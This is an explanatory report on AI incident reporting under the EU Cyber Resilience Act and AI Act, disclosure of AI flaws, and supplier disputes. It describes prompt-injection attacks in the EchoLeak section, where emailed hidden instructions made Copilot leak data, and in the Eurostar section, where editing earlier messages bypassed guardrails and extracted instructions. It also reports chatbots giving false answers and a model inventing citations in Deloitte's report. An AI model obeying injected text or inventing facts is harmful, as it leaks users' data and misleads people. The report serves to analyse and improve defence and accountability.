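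Another firm that uses the same library does not have to report merely because the flaw has a CVE number. *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), by the security firm Schutzwerk, suggests that a manufacturer ask whether its product contains the vulnerable code, whether an attacker can reach that code in the product, and whether anyone is exploiting it there. Germany's cybersecurity agency says that even a published method of attack does not trigger the duty to report unless an attack has been observed. The law firm Lewis Silkin describes the duty more broadly, as covering component flaws that are "exploitable" in the product. The narrower reading fits the law's recitals better, since they refer to a security breach that has already happened.

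If the library were free, its maintainers might have no reporting duty. The law generally doesn't cover software that people publish without commercial activity, and it has lighter rules for "stewards", the organisations that support such projects. The Munich firm would still have to report an attack on its own tool.

Until December 2027, the CRA requires the Munich firm to warn the authorities within a day but does not require it to tell the company in Prague. The firm would probably tell the company anyway, because it needs a fix. It would have less reason to if it had found a way around the flaw, and if it said nothing, other users of the library would remain exposed.

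### Does the law cover a hosted model?

The CRA does not cover a model that a customer only reaches over the internet. Under the July guidance, software counts as a product only if users obtain it and run it on their own systems. A phone app qualifies, but a website opened in a browser normally does not. If the recruiters in Lyon use the CV tool only through a browser, even the Munich firm has no duties under the CRA.

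Remote software can still come under the law as part of a product. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) lists three conditions: the software must process data remotely, the product must need it to perform at least one of its functions, and the product's manufacturer must have designed and developed it or had someone else do so under its responsibility.

If the Munich firm supplies an installed program, the part of the tool that runs on its own servers meets this test. The US company's model meets the first two conditions, since it runs remotely and the tool cannot score CVs without it. It does not meet the third, because the Munich firm neither designed nor commissioned it. In its draft guidance of March 2026, the European Commission limited "under the responsibility of the manufacturer" to software built solely for that manufacturer, excluding ready-made services it licenses. The final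 guidance keeps the three conditions and treats a standard storage service from another company as outside the product.

The hosted model is therefore outside the CRA when the Munich firm buys access to it. The US company doesn't have to report an attack on the model, and the firm has to treat the model much like a bought-in component by assessing the risk and protecting its own product. This conclusion is slightly uncertain because the general rules in the draft's chapter on remote software do not discuss AI models, and the guidance does not bind courts. The Commission is also working on how the CRA and the AI Act fit together.

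The same model can fall under the law when its developer includes it in a product of its own. If the US company offers its chatbot as a phone app, it has designed both the app and the model the app depends on, so the model should count as part of the product. The US company could then have to report an attack through the app within 24 hours. If the same attack came through the Munich firm's tool, only the Munich firm would have to report it.

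CMS's *AI in every product* argues that it makes little legal difference whether a firm uses a commercial API or an open model, because the firm is the manufacturer of its own product either way. This is right about the firm's role, provided it has a product that the law covers, but the choice affects its duties towards the supplier. A downloaded model that runs inside the product is plausibly a component, so the duty to report flaws upstream under Article 13(6) would apply. For hosted services, the Commission's draft does not mention that duty and calls only for care similar to what Article 13(5) requires when manufacturers choose components. The duty to tell the model's developer about a flaw is therefore clearest for open weights, where the developer is least able to correct the copies already in use.

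Under the draft, even a major change that a supplier makes to a hosted service should not count as a substantial modification of the manufacturer's product, because the manufacturer does not control it. The AI Act leaves the same question open when a model provider updates its model. The manufacturer may still have to revise its risk assessment, and the Commission encourages it to make sure that suppliers tell it about changes. The CRA does not require the supplier to do so, so the Munich firm would again have to rely on its contract.

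### The reporting platform so far

ENISA opened the platform on 11 September 2026, the day the duty began. As of early December, it does not appear to have published how many reports it has received, and there is little evidence of how well the system works in an emergency.

The available information covers only the platform's design. The platform accepts only compulsory reports, and ENISA has postponed voluntary ones without giving a new date. A researcher or company that wants to report an unexploited flaw must therefore use another channel. ENISA plans no automatic connection for now, so someone has to sign in and fill in the form. It advises companies to register only when they have something to report, and they can submit their first report before the check on their authority is complete.

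The form also omits the time when the manufacturer became aware of an exploited vulnerability, although both early deadlines run from that time. The independent guide *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (cyberresilienceact.eu, 2026) concludes that companies will have to prove it from their own records. For a severe incident, the form records when the company detected it, which may be before the company was reasonably certain what had happened.

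### Compared with the AI Act

The table compares the CRA with the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which do not yet apply.

| | Cyber Resilience Act | AI Act, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Who hears first? | A national CSIRT and ENISA, from the manufacturer | The system provider, from the deployer; the authorities hear next |
| Must information travel upstream? | Yes, from the product's maker to the component's maker, from 11 December 2027 | From deployer to system provider, but not on to the model provider unless a contract requires it |
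| What starts the clock? | Reasonable certainty that attackers have exploited the manufacturer's product or that a severe incident has affected its security | Awareness of a serious incident; a likely causal link makes the report due immediately |

The AI Act requires the deployer to report incidents, which is an advantage over the CRA. Under the CRA, the agency in Lyon has no duty to report an attack, so the Munich firm has to learn of it from a complaint, its own monitoring or the press. Once the firm knows, reporting is simpler under the CRA. One report reaches every country where the product is on sale, whereas under Article 73 of the AI Act the firm would have to report separately to France, Italy and Austria.

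The CRA is also stronger further up the supply chain because Article 13(6) does not depend on a contract or on who sold the component. It therefore avoids the reseller problem that weakens Article 25(4) of the AI Act. It works partly because software maintainers usually have a public address for security reports, and because one company can describe a vulnerability and another can reproduce it. People disagree about whether flaws in AI models are similar enough to software vulnerabilities for this to work.

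The reporting deadlines under the AI Act and the CRA differ in what triggers them as well as in length. The AI Act's deadline starts running when an AI system has led to serious harm, whatever the cause. The CRA's can start before anyone has suffered such harm, but usually only when there is an attacker. If someone used a malicious CV to steal applicants' files, the Munich firm might have to send a warning under the CRA the next day, while still unsure whether the theft was a serious incident under the AI Act. The biased scores could trigger only the AI Act's deadline.

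The CRA and the AI Act also treat older products differently. The CRA's reporting duty covers products that were on the market before the duty began, and it continues after the manufacturer stops supporting them. The AI Act exempts high-risk systems already in service until their design changes significantly. If the Munich firm launched an installed version of its tool in November 2027 and never changed it, the firm would have to report an attack on the tool ten years later, but might never have to report that the tool discriminated.

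## Does vulnerability disclosure work for flaws in AI models?

Vulnerability disclosure can work for AI products when the flaw needs an attacker and one company controls the software that has to change. It works much less well for behavioural flaws, which make a model tend to produce harmful or wrong outputs even without an attacker. The biased scores in Lyon come from such a flaw.

CERT/CC defines a vulnerability as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a "flaw" more broadly, to include violations of policies on safety and other undesirable effects. The biased scores fit the broader definition but not CERT/CC's.

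### Why behavioural flaws fit the procedure badly

The maintainers of the PDF library could confirm the researcher's report by opening one malicious file. The Munich firm cannot convince the US company with a single CV, because the bias shows only as a difference between average scores.

Suppose the firm scores each CV under two names, and scores average 1.5 points lower under the second name. The difference varies between CVs, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the firm tests 25 CVs, the average difference has a standard error of 10/√25 = 2 points, so a difference of 1.5 could easily be due to chance. If it tests 400, the standard error falls to 0.5 points and chance becomes an unlikely explanation. To repeat the test, the US company would need the CVs, the Munich firm's instructions and the same version of the model. The firm would probably have to invent the CVs, because real ones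 contain personal data.

A programmer can repair the PDF library by rewriting the code that mishandles the file, but a model's behaviour comes from billions of weights, and engineers usually cannot find one that holds the bias. The US company can train the model further or filter its inputs and outputs, then measure again. This might reduce the difference from 1.5 points to 0.3 while making some unrelated answers worse. Someone then has to decide whether a difference of 0.3 points is small enough for the flaw to count as fixed.

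The flaw may return when the US company trains its next model. A software fix normally stays in the code from one version to the next, but a new model can learn the same bias from its training data. If the company announced a fix for version 5, the Munich firm would still have to test version 6.

Several companies' models may also have the same flaw. Companies could search their products for Log4j because the flaw was in that one library, but two models can share a bias without sharing any code, because they learned from similar text. No single maintainer can then release a fix, so each company has to test and correct its own model.

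Secrecy is harder to justify too. The bias in Lyon harms applicants without any attacker, so an embargo would mainly stop other recruiters from checking their own results. An early warning makes more sense, unless somebody could deliberately exploit the flaw.

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) argue in *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* that flaws in machine-learning models differ enough from software vulnerabilities to need their own procedure, called Coordinated Flaw Disclosure. CERT/CC sees more continuity. In its disclosure guide, it considers many of the challenges it first identified in internet-connected devices, such as household appliances, to be common to new kinds of networked systems, including AI. That is a good reason to keep the existing channels and coordinators, but keeping them doesn't solve the problem of proving a statistical flaw or deciding when a company has fixed it.

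### EchoLeak

Some AI flaws fit the usual procedure. In January 2025 the startup Aim Security told Microsoft about a flaw it called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Word, Outlook and other office programs. An attacker could email someone hidden instructions, and Copilot would follow them and leak the recipient's internal data, even if the recipient didn't click on anything.

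Microsoft fixed the Copilot flaw on its own servers, which avoided the slow spread of updates that followed Log4Shell. It rated the flaw critical and told customers they did not need to do anything, according to SecurityWeek.

Microsoft still took five months to fix the Copilot flaw. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that the company tried a fix in April and found further problems in May. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss thought five months was very long for such a flaw. He attributed the delay partly to the flaw's novelty, because it took time to involve the right Microsoft teams and explain the problem to them.

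Aim did not publish until 11 June, after Microsoft had finished its fix. Under a 90-day deadline, it would have published in April, while the fix was still incomplete. But the embargo meant that customers used a product with a critical flaw for five months without knowing about it. Microsoft said the flaw had not affected any of them.

Microsoft's fix protected only Copilot. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'*, describes the attack as an extended version of one already seen in a dozen products. He says it is possible wherever an AI system can access private data, reads text from strangers and can send data out. Gruss expects that a lasting solution will require redesigning AI agents so they separate trusted instructions from untrusted text. His company, Aim, sells protection against such attacks and so benefits from a broad warning, but Willison's conditions support the same conclusion.

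### The Model Context Protocol dispute

Microsoft accepted that EchoLeak was a flaw it had to fix. In 2026 Anthropic and the security company OX Security disagreed about whether the Model Context Protocol (MCP) had a flaw and whether Anthropic had to fix it. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 as a standard for connecting AI models to tools such as databases and search engines.

Developers can add MCP to their products with official software kits. For one type of connection, the kit starts a helper program on the same computer by running a command from the product, without checking whether the command is safe. If a product lets strangers influence the command, they may be able to take over the computer.

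OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* calls this a critical flaw in the design of MCP. OX repeatedly asked Anthropic to change the design, but Anthropic declined and called the behaviour "expected". OX also reported the problem to the makers of individual products in more than 30 separate disclosures, which it says led to at least ten CVEs. Its table lists ten products but gives two the same CVE number, which may be a mistake. At publication, the table marked only three of the ten as patched.

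OX estimates the scale at more than 150 million downloads, over 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable installations. The download figure is a poor measure of how many products are in danger, because one developer may download the same package many times and a product is exposed only if an outsider can influence the command. But the danger is real, since OX ran commands on six live services.

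VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* notes that "expected" is the only word Anthropic has explicitly put on the record. The claim that Anthropic considers the design a secure default comes from OX.

There is nevertheless a good case for Anthropic's position. This type of connection exists to start local programs, and the kit has no way to identify which programs a developer means to run. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's strongest technical argument is that filtering commands would either break the connection or move the danger one layer down. A developer who lets a stranger's text reach the command has arguably made a separate mistake. Kevin Curran, a professor of cybersecurity at Ulster University quoted in Muncaster's *AI Autopsy* (2026), thinks the problem looks more like applications failing to check their input than a bug in the protocol. Microsoft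 and LangChain, which makes a popular toolkit for AI applications, also told OX that the behaviour was by design, according to TechTalks' *Anthropic’s MCP vulnerability*.

OX's best argument is that Anthropic could change the official kits once, and every product that installed the update would benefit. Otherwise, thousands of developers, many without security training, must each write the same check correctly. Moshe Siman Tov Bustan, who leads OX's research team, proposes that the kits block arbitrary commands unless a developer allows them through a setting whose name makes the danger clear.

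This proposal answers much of Anthropic's case, because developers who need the feature could still use it. It would not protect a product whose developer turned the setting on carelessly, and some existing products would stop working until their makers changed them. But it would warn developers when they make the risky choice. Even Curran, whose view of the cause is closer to Anthropic's, expects unsafe configurations to persist for years because thousands of places need the fix. OX gains from the publicity because it sells software that detects the problem, but that does not weaken the argument for a safer default.

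The US National Security Agency also wants both sides to act. Its *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes the protocol as "flexible and underspecified", and calls for clearer specifications and more careful work by the developers who use it.

Coordinated disclosure depends on the maintainer accepting that there is something to fix. OX published its findings but could not make Anthropic change the kits. The Cyber Resilience Act's duty to report a component's flaw to its maker would not have helped either, because Anthropic already knew about it.

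### What has changed since

After OX's report, Anthropic updated its security guidance to tell developers to take care with this type of connection. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project's list of changes for its July revision does not include a change to the disputed default. The project's security policy warns that the local connection "is not a sandbox", meaning it does not confine the program it starts. Anyone who wants to run that program with fewer privileges has to isolate it themselves. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* concludes that the revision shifts critical security responsibilities to developers and platform operators.

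The project can make central changes when it chooses to. The same revision requires products to check which login service sent a response, if the response names one. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the standard, says this prevents an entire class of attacks.

The maintainers also coordinate fixes for the flaws they accept. When someone reports a flaw in the kit for one programming language, its maintainers check whether the other kits share it, so that they can all publish fixes together. On 20 October 2026 the project published five security notices about its TypeScript kit. KIberblick's *MCP-SDK* (2026) explains that for three of them, product developers must change their own code or settings as well as install the update.

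A different MCP flaw appeared in products whose makers had no common supplier. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* that Google, the bank JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, France's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang each fixed the same type of mistake. Their servers did not properly check the internet addresses that an AI agent asked them to contact. The researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin had predicted in May that teams with no shared code would make this mistake, and he reported the flaw to all five. Mohiuddin says five US federal servers still have unresolved findings.

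If several companies' models shared a bias, somebody would also have to find and persuade each company separately, and the evidence would be harder to produce.

### Reporting a flaw in a company's own model

AI companies accept reports about their own products, but mainly about vulnerabilities. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems, including four forms from three AI companies. They consulted experts between June and August 2025, so some details may have changed.

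| Form | What it covers | Required fields | Anonymous reports? | Coordination with other organisations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Vulnerabilities | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Google's AI vulnerability programme | Vulnerabilities | 8–9 | No | Yes |
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities | 4 | No | Yes |
| OpenAI's content report | Safety incidents | 6–9 | No | No |

HackerOne and Bugcrowd run reporting programmes for other organisations. If the Munich firm wanted to report biased scores, OpenAI's content report would be the closest fit, but it is the only one of the four that does not provide for coordination with other organisations. Google sends reports about harmful content to separate channels. Many of the AI researchers Longpre and colleagues spoke to did not know that OpenAI's and Anthropic's forms existed, or could not tell which one applied to a particular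 flaw.

Even where coordination is possible, other model providers may not learn of a flaw. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors whose models could have the same flaw. A company that warns a competitor helps improve a rival product and may have to admit that its own model is flawed.

The forms often lack fields for information that engineers need. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its exact version, where the user was and whether the user reached the model through a website, an API or another company's product. Most forms have a field only for the model's name. In the Lyon case, the agency may not even know the model's name, but the Munich firm should know most of the other details if it has kept good records.

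### Flaws that a company's models find elsewhere

AI companies also need rules for when their models find vulnerabilities in other people's software. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers open-source software, and closed-source software that Anthropic has permission to examine. Reports about Anthropic's own systems generally fall under a separate policy.

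Anthropic's current deadline for publicly sharing details of vulnerabilities it reports is 90 days. For those it reports from 1 January 2027, it aims to share details after 30 days if the flaw is critical or high in severity and after 45 days otherwise, or sooner if a fix comes out first. If attackers are already using a flaw, the target is 7 days. Anthropic may extend these periods, and it normally waits another 30 days after a fix before publishing full technical details.

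The shorter deadlines reflect how quickly AI tools can now find vulnerabilities, but they put pressure on maintainers. Microsoft, which has far more staff than most open-source projects, needed five months to fix EchoLeak. To reduce the burden, Anthropic has a person check each report, suggests fixes where it can, and agrees on a pace with a project before sending it many reports.

When a vulnerability pattern affects many projects at once, Anthropic aims to notify the affected parties and give every maintainer the information and support they need before it publishes. The Munich firm would benefit from a similar promise about flaws in the models it buys, but the policy covers only vulnerabilities in other people's software.

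### One report to every affected company

In 2024 a workshop on independent testing of AI called for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes at AI companies and better ways to share information about flaws. Longpre and others developed these ideas in a 2025 paper and argued that a report about a general-purpose model should reach every provider whose model might share the flaw. Lauren McIlvenny, a co-author of the paper, is quoted in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* as saying that this often fails because a person who finds a problem in one model usually does not check whether other vendors, or companies that build on their models, have the same weakness.

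FLARE-AI is a free website that Longpre and colleagues built to solve this problem. It accepts reports of behavioural flaws as well as vulnerabilities. The reporter first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Such material needs special handling because even possessing the evidence can be illegal. The answers determine the later questions. Only six fields are compulsory, though a detailed report can have up to 30.

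The site then produces a report in a standard format that computers can read and suggests where to send it. The reporter can choose among dozens of AI developers, security agencies, coordinators and incident databases. If the reporter chooses CERT/CC, specialists there review the report and may coordinate a response, as they do for ordinary software flaws.

If the Munich firm used FLARE-AI, it would report that the flaw had caused harm and could do so without a malicious user. Once the firm named the US company's model, the site would suggest that company as a recipient. The firm could add other model providers whose products might have the same bias. If the agency in Lyon filled in the form instead and knew only the name of the recruitment tool, the report might never reach the US company.

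Longpre and colleagues tested early versions of the form with security researchers, who used it to report real flaws they had found before. The testers pointed out problems such as ambiguous terms and questions that lacked an "unknown" option. Longpre and colleagues did not measure whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs. People who report vulnerabilities for a living are also likely to find the form easier than a recruiter would.

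FLARE-AI also does not yet have specific support for tracing a fault through a chain of suppliers like the one in the Lyon case. Longpre and colleagues leave that to future work, along with other flaws that spread through fine-tuning, APIs or shared training data. FLARE-AI also does not prepare reports for regulators such as the AI Office, so once the high-risk rules applied, the Munich firm would still have to send its own report to the French authority.

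## What happened when deployers and suppliers disputed who was responsible?

In the best-documented disputes, the company that dealt with the public usually had to answer to the public, even if it blamed its software or its supplier. Whoever controlled the faulty software had to fix it. In most of the disputes that follow, both sides accepted that something had gone wrong and argued about who was responsible. Anthropic and OX Security, however, disagreed about whether the Model Context Protocol had a flaw at all.

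### Air Canada's chatbot

The case over a chatbot that Air Canada ran on its own website became famous as a test of liability for AI, but no outside supplier took part in it. The chatbot also may not have used AI in the current sense. According to National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations*, an airline spokesperson said that it was developed before generative AI.

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It said customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket being issued. The answer linked to a page with the real policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Skift (2024) reports that Moffatt paid C$794.98 to fly from Vancouver to Toronto and C$845.38 to fly back. He applied for the lower fare on 17 November, the day after his return flight.

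Moffatt discovered the mistake when the airline refused his claim, and the two sides exchanged messages for a couple of months. According to Business Law Today, a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and noted the issue so that the airline could update it. Air Canada still would not refund the difference in fares.

Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said this in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity and called it "a remarkable submission". Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct policy elsewhere on its website.

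On 14 February 2024, after Moffatt had waited almost 15 months, the tribunal rejected both of Air Canada's arguments. It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. It ordered the airline to pay about C$812, of which about C$650 was damages and the rest was interest and fees.

The ruling leaves open how a company could show that it had taken enough care. Sookman (2024), a Canadian technology lawyer, regrets that Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about the nature of its chatbot. The airline might have explained how it trained and tested the chatbot, and argued that the answer was wrong but not negligent. A company that bought its chatbot from a foreign supplier would find this defence harder to make, because the supplier would hold many of the test records.

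The tribunal also did not have to divide responsibility along a supply chain. Lawyers at Pinsent Masons expect courts to place the risk at first on companies that use AI, particularly when consumers sue, but they think it will be more complicated when one company develops the tool and another uses it.

### McDonald's and Paradox.ai

McHire is a recruitment website where applicants for McDonald's restaurant jobs chat with a bot named Olivia. The US company Paradox.ai supplies the site, and about 90% of McDonald's franchisees use it.

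In June 2025 the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry examined McHire after reading complaints that Olivia gave nonsensical answers. They tried to manipulate the bot and failed, but found two serious weaknesses in the ordinary software around it. They explain in ian.sh's *Would you like an IDOR with that?* that they logged in as the administrator of a test restaurant by entering "123456" as both username and password. The site numbered every applicant's chat, and their test application's number was slightly above 64 million. When they requested a lower number, the server returned another applicant's name and contact details without checking whether they were allowed to see them.

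Neither company had published an address for security reports, so the researchers emailed people more or less at random. The response was nevertheless quick (times are US Eastern):

- 30 June, 5:46 p.m.: the researchers report the flaws to both companies.
- 6:24 p.m.: McDonald's confirms receipt and asks for technical details.
- 7:31 p.m.: the password no longer works.
- 1 July, 10:18 p.m.: Paradox.ai confirms that it has resolved the issues.

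McDonald's responded first, but only its supplier, Paradox.ai, could fix the security flaw. McDonald's said it was disappointed in Paradox.ai and told it to fix the problem immediately. Paradox.ai accepted the blame, writing in its *Responsible Security Update* (2025), "We take responsibility for this issue. Full stop." Its chief legal officer, Stephanie King, also said "We own this", according to AI Magazine (2025).

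The researchers wrote that anyone could have retrieved the personal data of more than 64 million applicants. Paradox.ai stressed that the researchers had viewed the details of only five candidates, and that most of the chat records contained no personal information. The two accounts don't conflict over how many people's data was seen. But to judge how many people were at risk, an outsider has to choose between an estimate based on record numbers and the word of the company that made the mistake.

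Paradox.ai accepted blame, but that did not settle who should have found the password. The account dated from 2019, and neither company removed it for almost six years. In Communications of the ACM's *You Deserve Some Cybersecurity Today*, the security adviser Adam Pilton says that customer and vendor typically share responsibility for checking default passwords, and that failures often occur when each assumes the other will do it. Tony Smales, of the consultancy ThinOps, assigns primary responsibility to Paradox.ai because the account was on its systems and outside McDonald's own login controls. But Smales thinks McDonald's should have demanded proof before launch that no default passwords remained.

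Smales's division is sensible. McDonald's could not have searched Paradox.ai's systems for forgotten accounts, but it could have refused to launch without evidence that someone had done so. The small recruitment agency in Lyon is in a similar position but has much less power than McDonald's to demand evidence from its supplier.

Customers also depend on the supplier to tell them how far a problem extends. Paradox.ai said the incident affected only one client. Krebs on Security (2025) then reported a separate breach from June 2025, in which malware stole hundreds of passwords from the device of a Paradox.ai developer in Vietnam. The developer had at one point used the same seven-digit password for the accounts of several large clients, including Pepsi and Lockheed Martin. Paradox.ai replied that few of the stolen passwords still worked and that it had required a stronger login method since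 2020, but the stolen data also included the developer's credentials for that login system.

Paradox.ai passed two security audits in 2019. It told Krebs that it had not held its contractors to its internal standards at the time but had since changed this. A client that relied on those audits would have had little reason to ask about a contractor's computer in another country.

Paradox.ai promised a public security contact and rewards for people who report flaws. Communications of the ACM later found no sign that either was in place.

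### Eurostar's chatbot

Pen Test Partners, a British security firm, found flaws in a customer-service chatbot on the website of Eurostar, which runs trains between London and continental Europe. The chatbot used a large language model, but the dispute was between Eurostar and Pen Test Partners, and no model provider appears to have taken part.

Pen Test Partners got past the safety restrictions on Eurostar's chatbot, extracted some of its internal instructions and made it display web code of their choosing, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The restrictions failed because the server checked only the newest message. A user could send a harmless new message and rewrite an earlier one, which the model would still read. Eurostar could correct this in its own software without changing the model.

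Unlike Paradox.ai, Eurostar had a published procedure for reporting vulnerabilities. Pen Test Partners used it on 11 June 2025 and got no response. Hackread's *Eurostar Accused Researchers of Blackmail for Reporting AI Chatbot Flaws* reports that the firm tracked down Eurostar's head of security on LinkedIn on 7 July. Eurostar then had "no record" of the warnings. It had apparently handed its reporting process to an outside company at about the time the warnings arrived.

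The exchange became hostile. A Eurostar security executive suggested that the researchers' continued attempts to draw attention to the flaws could look like blackmail. Pen Test Partners said it had acted in good faith. The researchers had followed Eurostar's own procedure, and there is no indication that they asked for money, though almost everything known about these messages comes from them.

According to City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed*, Eurostar maintains that no customer data was at risk because the chatbot was not connected to customer accounts or internal systems. SiliconANGLE also describes the chatbot as unconnected to sensitive data. The researchers were partly concerned that the same flaws would be more serious if Eurostar later let the chatbot handle bookings. Eurostar fixed the flaws, and the story became public in December 2025.

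The delay arose mainly because a handover between Eurostar and its contractor broke the channel for warnings, and the researchers had to find another one themselves. The difficulty of the repair had little to do with it. The agency in Lyon could lose weeks in the same way if it sent its complaint to an address that the Munich firm had just outsourced.

### Deloitte Australia's report

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consulting firm Deloitte, for about A$440,000, to review a welfare system that automatically penalises jobseekers. The department published Deloitte's report on 4 July 2025.

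The supply chain was unusual because the customer provided the AI tool. Deloitte used OpenAI's GPT-4o through Microsoft's Azure cloud service. The department held the licence, and the tool ran in the department's Azure account, according to Briefly's *Deloitte is giving the Australian government a partial refund*, which relays Business Insider's reporting. The original report disclosed none of this.

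The report also cited academic work that did not exist (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*). Language models often invent plausible references, a tendency specialists call hallucination. A welfare academic noticed the errors and contacted a journalist, who asked the department about them in August.

In an email DEWR has released, a deputy secretary called the allegations serious and asked Deloitte to respond by close of business that day. On 27 August the department forwarded another query from the journalist, this time about court cases the report had cited.

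Deloitte confirmed that some footnotes and references were incorrect. A corrected version, which disclosed the use of GPT-4o, appeared in early October. The department said the recommendations had not changed. Deloitte refunded more than A$97,000, according to CFO Dive, or about 22% of the contract's original value. On 14 October, Deloitte (2025) apologised in writing to the head of the department.

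Neither side seems to have blamed OpenAI or Microsoft. Pointing out that the department had supplied the tool would have been a weak excuse for Deloitte, which had a duty to get the report right. Clients pay consultants partly to check that cited papers exist, and anyone can do this without access to the model, its logs or its maker.

The recruiter in Lyon doesn't have those means, because nothing in a shortlist is as easy to check as a citation. The Deloitte case is a good reason to hold AI users accountable for mistakes they could have caught, but it doesn't justify treating every deployer the same way.

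### The CrowdStrike outage

The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 involved ordinary software, but the chain of events was similar to the one in Lyon. A supplier changed a component remotely, and its customers' services failed.

CrowdStrike, a US security company, supplies Falcon, a program that monitors computers for attacks. Falcon runs so deep inside Microsoft's Windows that a fault in it can crash the whole computer. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike released a defective update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate.

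CrowdStrike withdrew the update 78 minutes after releasing it. This protected computers that had not yet installed it, but crashed machines often could not download a correction. Much of the repair therefore fell to customers, who had not caused the failure. Their staff had to restart many machines by hand and delete the faulty file.

Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and took longer to recover than its main competitors. It blamed CrowdStrike for releasing an update without proper testing. CrowdStrike blamed the length of the disruption on Delta's systems and said the airline had turned down its offers of help. Delta replied that the useful offers had come too late.

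Microsoft gave an account similar to CrowdStrike's. In August 2024 its lawyer wrote that Microsoft had offered Delta free help every day from 19 to 23 July and that Delta had declined each time. The lawyer suggested that Delta declined because the system it was struggling most to restore, which tracked and scheduled its crews, ran on other companies' technology and not on Windows. Delta answered that it had invested billions of dollars in its IT.

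The companies were partly arguing about different things. CrowdStrike's update can have caused the crash even if Delta's preparations slowed the recovery. CrowdStrike and Microsoft also couldn't have rebuilt Delta's crew schedules without Delta, because only Delta knew where its pilots were and who could fly next. Similarly, in Lyon, the US company could return to the old model within minutes, but the agency would still have to find the applicants the tool had wrongly rejected.

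The US Department of Transportation treated the cancellations as "controllable" by the airline before the companies had settled their dispute, so Delta had to honour its commitments to stranded passengers whether or not it could recover the money from CrowdStrike. The department also opened an investigation into Delta's response, which it closed in June 2026, according to iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*.

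Delta and CrowdStrike sued each other in October 2024. Delta put its losses at about $500 million. In May 2025 a Georgia state judge, Kelly Lee Ellerbe, allowed part of Delta's case to continue. News outlets disagreed about how much of the case survived. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reported that Delta could pursue much of its lawsuit, while Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* reported that the judge had dismissed most of it.

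The order removed claims of intentional misrepresentation and fraud by omission but let Delta try to prove that CrowdStrike had been grossly negligent, meaning far more careless than an ordinary mistake. That claim matters most to how much Delta can recover. CrowdStrike's lawyer, Michael Carlinsky, expects the contract to limit any surviving claims to "single-digit-millions of dollars", less than 2% of what Delta says it lost. Ilia Kolochenko, a cybersecurity lawyer quoted by Security Management, had warned before the ruling that such contract terms can leave a customer with only a nominal victory.

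Delta's suit does not appear to have reached trial or a settlement by early December 2026, almost two and a half years after the outage. Some other companies recovered money from their insurers sooner. United Airlines says seven insurers paid its claim for the same outage, and it is suing an eighth for $5 million, according to Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026).

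### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026 a US missile hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, and killed an estimated 120 children. The US military was using Maven, a targeting system from the US company Palantir that draws on several AI tools, including Anthropic's Claude.

In June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played. "We don't know exactly how these models were used," he told Bloomberg, as quoted by The Next Web (2026). He also said that the use had not violated Anthropic's policies, and that he thought a human had made the final decision, as the company's principle requires. Anthropic probably could not have confirmed this without access to the records.

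Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault in the deadly strike on a school in Iran, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blamed people rather than AI. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance at the school, but anyone who did not compare them with older images could easily have mistaken the school for part of the military base.

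The Pentagon began an investigation in March. In July, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress were demanding its findings. Bloomberg reported in October that the findings would stay private until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). They were still unpublished on 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Until the Pentagon releases them, outsiders cannot tell whether Claude contributed to the choice of target, and Anthropic may not be able to either.

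### Who acts first, and who is held to account

The table leaves out Minab, where the basic facts about the model's role are still missing.

| Case | Who noticed the problem? | How fast was the response? | Who answered for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada | A customer | Almost 15 months from claim to ruling | Air Canada, which paid about C$812 |
| McDonald's and Paradox.ai | Outside researchers | 1 hour 45 minutes to disable the password; about 28 hours to confirm the full repair | Paradox.ai, which accepted responsibility |
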